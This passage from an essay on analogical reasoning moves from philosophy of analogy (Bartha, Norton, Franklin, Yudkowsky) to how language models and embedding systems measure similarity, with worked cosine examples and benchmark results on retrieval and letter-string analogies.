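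His other example also compares sound and light. A violin string vibrates at a basic frequency and at whole-number multiples of it. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms might produce light in a similar way, so they looked for simple whole-number ratios between the frequencies of light that hydrogen gives off. The idea failed, and quantum theory eventually explained these frequencies very differently. Bartha thinks the idea was still worth testing, although the physicists had no independent evidence that atoms behave like strings. On Norton's account, they had no justification for the inference.

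Bartha's view is better for deciding what to investigate, because requiring the connecting fact first would exclude many useful guesses. Norton's advice is better for deciding what to believe. The physicists, for example, could not have settled whether light has a medium by studying the analogy more closely.

### Franklin and the lightning rod

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" that people could produce indoors. Among other things, both give off light of the same colour, move fast along a crooked path, make a noise, travel through metals, melt metals, kill animals and smell of sulphur. Pointed objects attract the electrical fluid, so Franklin thought they would probably attract lightning too, and he called for an experiment. In May 1752, experimenters in France drew sparks from a tall pointed iron rod during a thunderstorm.

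Under Hesse's causal condition, Franklin's argument was unacceptable, because nobody knew of a causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points. This is a good reason to relax the condition. Bartha accepts the argument because the properties and the attraction occurred together in the laboratory, and he counts a correlation as a link. The correlation was odd, though, because all the observations were of one kind of thing.

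Norton's approach helps explain why the list was persuasive. If lightning is a large electrical discharge, points should attract it for the same reason that they attract a small one. The twelve similarities are evidence that lightning is such a discharge. Travelling along a wire is better evidence than giving off light, melting metals or killing animals, because fire also does those three things. However, Franklin had little other evidence that lightning was electrical, so Bartha could reply that the experiment had to establish that fact.

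### Will a network think because it resembles a brain?

In his June 2008 blog post *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, attacked arguments from resemblance. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* summarises his argument that things that look alike may work differently, and that studying one seldom explains another unless they are alike at a deep level. Yudkowsky's main target was the argument that an artificial neural network will be intelligent because, like a brain, it consists of many simple units working in parallel. He contrasted this with a computer chip, which adds because its designers understood addition well enough to show that the circuits would carry it out, not because it resembles an abacus.

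In a follow-up, *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky asked why people compared these networks to a human brain rather than an earthworm's. This is a strong objection in Bartha's terms, because it attacks the link in the base. An earthworm's neurons also work in parallel, so that alone can't produce human intelligence.

Some readers replied that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, since few researchers thought that connecting enough units would be sufficient. He answered by naming a company that had raised millions of dollars on such claims. Another reply was that someone who understands a subject better may see a causal similarity where others see only a superficial one. That is possible, but the person who sees the causal similarity should be able to say what it is.

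One commenter defended analogy as a way to generate guesses. Birds fly by flapping their wings, so flapping wings are worth trying in a flying machine, though they may not work. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) calls analogies "generative" when they suggest a research strategy instead of predicting a property. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a problem of translating a four-letter code into a twenty-letter one. Ratti and Zuchowski judge such analogies by whether they lead to fruitful research.

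By that standard, the comparison between networks and brains was very good, because neural networks have since become capable at a wide range of tasks. Yudkowsky had also written that nobody would design artificial intelligence without being able to explain what intelligence is. This now looks wrong, because developers train networks to do many things that they can't fully explain. His defenders reply that resemblance to a brain was never the reason these networks work. The network's design and training matter too, and a similar network trained only on chess couldn't hold a conversation. The resemblance was a good reason to try neural networks, but it didn't justify confidence that any particular one would think.

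### When appearances are good evidence

Franklin's list consisted mostly of things anyone could see, hear or smell, and it led him to the right conclusion. Surface similarities can be good evidence. In 1989 Medin and the psychologist Andrew Ortony argued that deeper properties often produce or limit the ones people notice, so judging by appearance is a sensible habit. Their argument would explain Gentner's observation that things that look alike are often alike in their relations too.

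How strong this evidence is depends on how often the same appearance occurs without the hidden property:

odds after = odds before × P(appearance | property) ÷ P(appearance | no property)

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing drugs with a chemical structure similar to morphine's. He noticed that one of them, meperidine, made mice curve their tails into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that it might relieve pain as morphine does, and later tests showed that it did. Suppose that one in 100 such compounds is a strong painkiller, and that 90% of the painkillers curve the tail but only 1% of the others do. A curved tail then raises the odds from 1:99 to 90:99, a chance of about 48%. If 30% of the other compounds also curved the tail, the chance would be only 3%. (These percentages are invented.)

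A similarity in appearance can also be good evidence for one conclusion and useless for another. A whale is shaped like a fish because a streamlined body moves through water more easily. The shape is therefore good evidence about how whales swim but not about how they breathe, which they do with lungs instead of gills.

Appearance is least reliable as evidence of other properties when natural selection or people have favoured the appearance itself. Many hoverflies have the black and yellow stripes of a wasp but no sting. Natural selection has favoured the stripes because birds that have learned to avoid wasps tend to avoid these hoverflies too. People deliberately copy appearance alone when they forge a banknote or make a plastic heart.

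A connection that is reliable in one place can also fail in another. On Earth, a huge low-lying basin usually holds an ocean because there is plenty of water and enough air pressure to keep the water liquid. The moon has almost no air, so water on its surface would boil away or freeze, even in a basin that looked like a sea.

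## Similarity in language models and other machine reasoners

Most programs that search text or pictures today learn from examples what counts as similar. A neural network turns each word, sentence or picture into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, and training adjusts the network until items that belong together have similar lists. The training examples determine which items belong together, so the learned measure of similarity can reflect surface features, structure or function, and it isn't always the one users expect.

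### Cosine similarity

To compare two vectors, programs usually calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in one vector leaves the cosine unchanged, because it changes the vector's length but not its direction.

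Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything alone, but we can make small vectors by counting. This table shows how often three words occur in three invented texts:

| | Café review | Breakfast scene in a novel | History of an Assam plantation |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| cup | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| tea | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each row has a length of 5. The cosine for coffee and cup is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 0 × 0) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, while for coffee and tea it is only 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36. Now suppose we count how often each word directly follows three other words:

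| | after "brew" | after "hot" | after "chipped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| tea | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| cup | 0 | 3 | 4 |

In the second table, coffee and tea score 0.96, and coffee and cup score 0.36. This table groups words that can replace each other in a sentence, while the first groups words on the same topic. Coffee and tea are similar because both are drinks, whereas coffee and cup are only associated, but a score of 0.96 alone doesn't show which relation it reflects.

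An object closely associated with a tool may be a poor substitute for it. A ruler is associated with a pair of compasses, but a teapot with a round base is more useful for drawing a circle. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, a 2023 study of models that are now old, tested choices of both associated objects and substitutes. GPT-4 picked the associated object 83.3% of the time, about as often as people did. When the task was to find a substitute, it picked the useful object 75.9% of the time, less often than people did.

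Words can also have similar embeddings because they are spelled alike, even when their meanings are unrelated. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) compared several ways of representing concepts with how people sort things. People put a crowbar with carpenter's tools. The embedding of "crowbar" had a cosine of 0.735 with "crow" and no more than 0.32 with any other tool, and nine of its ten nearest neighbours were birds. The model had split "crowbar" into pieces, the first of which was "crow", and averaged their vectors.

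### What the training pairs decide

Differences between word vectors can capture relations. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". This appears to reflect structural similarity, though the best-known tests of such word analogies consist largely of grammatical forms, such as "member" and "members" (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, 2025). People can complete grammatical analogies without knowing what the words mean. For example, anyone who sees "try" become "trying" can turn the made-up verb "zoop" into "zooping".

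In *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, Gawin (2025) tested whether embeddings group pairs of concepts by relation. The 3,600 pairs included kinds and categories (dog and animal), parts and wholes (wheel and car), and things and their functions (stove and cooking). A simple classifier trained on vectors from BERT, an early language model, identified the type of relation correctly 79% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But pairs with the same relation were hardly any closer together than pairs with different relations. The correlation between distance (1 minus the cosine) and having a different relation was only 0.04. After Gawin trained BERT itself to identify the relation, the correlation rose to 0.77.

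The vectors therefore contained the information, but the cosine didn't reflect it. A classifier can give some of a vector's numbers more weight than others, much as one can stretch an axis in a conceptual space, while the cosine applies one fixed rule to all of them.

The same thing happens with much newer models. In *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026) collected 270 pairs of mathematical statements that mean the same thing in the language of different fields. Set theory, for example, defines the identity map as the function that sends each element to itself, while category theory defines it as the arrow that changes nothing when combined with another arrow. Existing embedding models mostly grouped the statements by field, and the best one ranked the equivalent statement first only 25% of the time.

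Ye and colleagues then retrained Qwen3-Embedding-8B on 118,334 mathematical statements, each in several versions, such as ordinary English and the formal language Lean. Training made the model's representations of the same statement more similar and those of different statements less similar. The share of equivalent statements ranked first rose from 17.0% to 27.2%, although the training examples didn't include the test pairs. But the model got worse at spotting duplicate questions on a mathematics forum, where its score fell from 0.859 to 0.821. Choosing which statements to pair in training amounts to choosing the respect, in Goodman's sense, in which they count as similar, and a model that improves in one respect can get worse in another.

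### A relational measure for pictures

A row of matches at successive stages of burning is like a row of bananas at successive stages of ripening, because both show something changing over time. Standard measures of image similarity miss this likeness. Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Visual Similarity*, attribute this to the training data, in which people have labelled pictures by what they show, such as "Bernese mountain dog", or judged which of two pictures looks more like a third. A program trained on such data isn't rewarded for treating the matches and the bananas as similar.

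To build different data, the researchers first trained a model to pick out pictures with a pattern that could be reused in another picture. It kept about seven in every thousand pictures from a large public collection, leaving 114,881. They then assembled 532 groups of two to ten pictures that shared a pattern, and had a model write one caption for each group with the objects left blank, such as "transformation of {subject} over time". After people checked these captions, the researchers used them to train another model to caption all the other pictures in the same way.

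Third, they trained a model that handles both pictures and text to place each picture near its own caption and away from the others. For each picture, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −ln [e^(s₁) ÷ (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)]

Here s₁ is the picture's cosine with its own caption, divided by a constant, and s₂ and the rest are the same quantity for the other captions. Suppose the constant is 0.1 and there is only one other caption. If the cosine is 0.6 with the picture's own caption and 0.4 with the other, the loss is 0.127. If training moves the cosines to 0.7 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.007.

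The caption vectors come from an ordinary text-embedding model that stays fixed, so the method removes the objects from the words and relies on the similarity of what remains. Captions written from single pictures worked badly because they kept mentioning the objects. This resembles the finding that people notice a shared structure more easily when they compare examples.

The researchers tested the measure against others by having each one find the closest match for each of 1,000 query pictures in a set of about 28,000. GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, rated how relationally similar each match was to its query, from 0 to 10.

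| Measure | What it learned from | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | judgments of which pictures look alike | 4.56 |
| DINO | pictures alone | 5.14 |
| CLIP | pictures with ordinary captions | 5.91 |
| the new measure | pictures with captions that leave out the objects | 6.77 |

People compared the new measure's matches with those of each rival and could call a tie. They preferred the new measure's matches in 42.5% to 60.7% of cases, depending on the rival. Retraining CLIP and DINO on the new captions improved their scores but still left them below the new measure, perhaps because recognising the similarity between a matchstick burning down and a banana ripening takes knowledge of the world.

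The improvement over CLIP is less than one point out of ten, and the queries came from the same filtered collection as the training pictures. Nguyen and colleagues also note that a picture can contain several relational patterns, and they have no settled way for a user to specify which one matters.

### Searching by embedding

Many systems use embeddings to search a memory, so their errors can resemble those of people who recall a story with the same characters but the wrong plot. For example, suppose a problem asks how many positive whole numbers n satisfy n² < 50. The answer is seven. Asking how many sizes of square floor one can cover with fewer than 50 square tiles is the same problem in different words. Changing "<" to ">" alters only one character but makes the answer infinite, so a search that favors similar wording could retrieve the wrong problem.

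Rashid and Kellis's *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) tested embedding models on cases like these, using 500 competition problems from the *MathNet* benchmark (2026). In MathNet's own tests, even the strongest embedding models had ranked an equivalent problem first only about 5% of the time. Each of the 500 problems had lightly and heavily disguised equivalents, as well as near-copies whose mathematics was different. The models searched a collection of 117,088 problems.

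| Embedding model | Disguise | Equivalent ranked first | Equivalent in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | light | 12.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemini | heavy | 0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen | light | 8.6% | 95.2% |
| Qwen | heavy | 0% | 21.0% |

In one case, a copy of the original problem with a single inequality reversed had a cosine similarity of 0.860 with the original. The equivalent problem, with its variables renamed, had 0.821 and ranked fourth. When the models ranked a wrong problem first, that problem nearly always shared more wording with the original than the equivalent did.

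The benchmark's designers had planted the near-copies to make the test hard, so Rashid and Kellis also used 336 records of a simulated robot doing household tasks, such as heating something and putting it somewhere. When a correct match had to follow the same procedure with a different object and a different container, the three embedding models they tested ranked a correct match first for 6.8% to 11.0% of 118 requests, compared with 14.1% expected from picking at random.

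In the household tasks, the models clearly favour shared objects, but they don't ignore the procedure. The strict rule counts a record of heating the same object in the same way as an error, although it matches the request in both surface and structure. When such records counted as correct, the models succeeded 50.0% to 75.4% of the time, compared with 16.9% by chance. The paper's conclusion that the models follow literal words instead of structure is therefore too strong for these tasks.

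Shared words were also a useful clue in these records. Sorting the top ten results by word overlap improved the rankings for household tasks but worsened them for lightly disguised mathematics, where the shared words had been deliberately removed.

*Teaching Through Analogies* (2026) reports that embedding models found more scientific analogies when the text included a concept's parts as well as its name. But examples with similar embeddings don't always make up for missing structure. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026), language models that looked up earlier sentences while judging grammar improved most when those sentences contained the relevant construction, while sentences that were similar only in meaning mostly didn't help.

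### What a model can work out by reading

Cosine similarity reduces a comparison to one number that is the same in both directions. It therefore can't show that an infected zebra is stronger evidence about lions than an infected lion is about zebras, or which parts of the two items correspond. A language model given both items can match their parts, detect a reversed inequality and write out what follows. The model also computes with vectors, but it uses at least one for each piece of text and updates them as it processes the text. Its embeddings are therefore a poor guide to what it can infer.

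Rashid and Kellis had three smaller language models read the top ten problems from each search and choose the one that needed the same method. This is the two-stage design of MAC/FAC, with a language model in place of the structural matcher. When the problems were lightly disguised, Claude Haiku 4.5 closed 58.1% of the gap between the Gemini embedding's first-place and top-ten results. This corresponds to an increase in the share of equivalents in first place from 12.2% to about 62%. When the problems were heavily disguised, Haiku closed only 5.4% of the gap, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed 44.4%.

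These models answered with only a number. When Gemini had to reason step by step first, it did about twice as well on lightly disguised problems but only half as well on heavily disguised ones. Memory may also explain some of the success. In one of six comparisons, the gain was reliably larger for problems from famous competitions, which the model had probably seen in training.

The contrast is bigger with stories. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) used short stories that illustrate proverbs, so two stories can have the same moral and nothing else in common. Models had to rank stories with the same moral above others, and a perfect ranking scored 1. Rankings based on cosines between vectors from small, open Llama models scored about 0.32, and classifiers trained on those vectors reached 0.35. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which read the stories and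 rated each one, scored about 0.82.

Those two models are also much larger than the Llama models, which scored only about 0.35 when they read the stories. The experiment therefore shows that good inference about story structure is possible, but not how much of it comes from reading rather than from a better model. The opposite pattern occurred in a task about matching phrases in Latin sermons, where classifiers trained on Llama's vectors scored 0.93 but the model scored under 0.2 when asked directly. The vectors contained useful information that the model failed to use, although distance in the text alone gave a score of 0.98.

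Failing to find an equivalent problem may not matter if the model can solve the original unaided. Rashid and Kellis gave a solver 210 mathematics problems, either alone, with a misleading similar problem, or with the true equivalent and its solution. The solver got 67% to 70% right in every condition. It was already correct on nearly every problem it finished within its length limit, so an analogy could do little to improve its accuracy.

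### Tests of analogy

The letter puzzles that Copycat solved have become a standard test for language models. Researchers now often scramble the alphabet so that a model can't rely on familiar sequences. If the alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z, and mqa changes to mqt, then qat should change to qaz.

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 such puzzles in November 2026. The rule involved neighbouring letters in half of the puzzles and letters two places apart in the other half, so that mqa would change to mqz.

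| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

Four of the five models did better on the harder puzzles than people in an earlier study, who got 51.5% right. The weaker models had particular trouble finding and replacing a letter that was out of order. Qwen solved 3% of the harder puzzles of this type, and GLM solved 7%.

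The test used a single scrambled alphabet and six simple rules. An earlier set of puzzles with the same design has been online since at least 2024, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. Still, these results supersede a dispute that began with much weaker models.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of its analogy problems without any training on them. The problems included a text version of Raven's matrices. Critics suspected that the model had seen similar problems before. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had set out a way to check this by changing the usual conditions of a task while keeping the reasoning the same. A model's performance should drop if it depends on familiar cases and stay about the same if it has a general method.

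In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) applied this test with scrambled alphabets and other changes. The GPT models of the time did worse on most of the altered problems, while people's performance fell less. On story analogies, the order of the answers affected the models' choices but not people's. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models were often less robust than people at analogy.

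Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a scrambled alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. A model might identify the rule but miscount. When GPT-4 could write and run code to look up positions, its accuracy rose to about that of 196 human participants. Without code, it did significantly worse than people. In addition, 46% of its errors followed a valid but simpler rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

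This reply explained the failure on scrambled alphabets well, but not the effect of answer order on stories. It also left open whether a model that needs code to track positions has the same ability as a person who doesn't. The newer results make that objection less important. Long and colleagues mention no code in their set-up, and GPT-5.4's accuracy on neighbouring letters rose from 89.33% to 99.17% when they increased its reasoning effort. This fits the counting explanation, since extra steps let a model track positions, but the scores alone don't show what the steps did.

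### Do machines need a symbolic matcher?

Gentner and Forbus argue for combining learned systems with symbolic ones such as the structure-mapping engine. They say a symbolic system can learn from one example at a time, while deep learning usually requires a separate training phase and much more data. A symbolic system also leaves a record that people can inspect, showing which elements it paired and which inferences it carried over. Nguyen and colleagues, by comparison, needed over 100,000 pictures to train a relational measure, which scores two pictures without showing which of their elements correspond.

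Researchers have built several hybrids. In some, a neural network recognises objects in images and passes them to CogSketch. Others use a language model to help a symbolic system learn by reading, or use embeddings when scoring possible matches.

In 2025 Gentner and Forbus called it an open question whether generative AI can process analogies without a symbolic system. GPT-5.4's results are strong evidence that it can, at least for short puzzles with a clear rule, and the results with proverb stories suggest that this extends to material with less clear rules. A defender of hybrid systems could reply that GPT-4 needed computer code, a symbolic tool, to reach human level, and that reasoning written out in words is also symbolic. But if so, a language model can produce the symbols it needs and get the right answer without a separate matcher.

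A stronger argument for symbolic matchers is that people can inspect their matches. A language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, whereas the engine's list of paired elements is the match that it scored. A doctor or an engineer who has to check an analogy before acting on it may therefore have a good reason to use a symbolic matcher, even if a language model gives the right answer more often.
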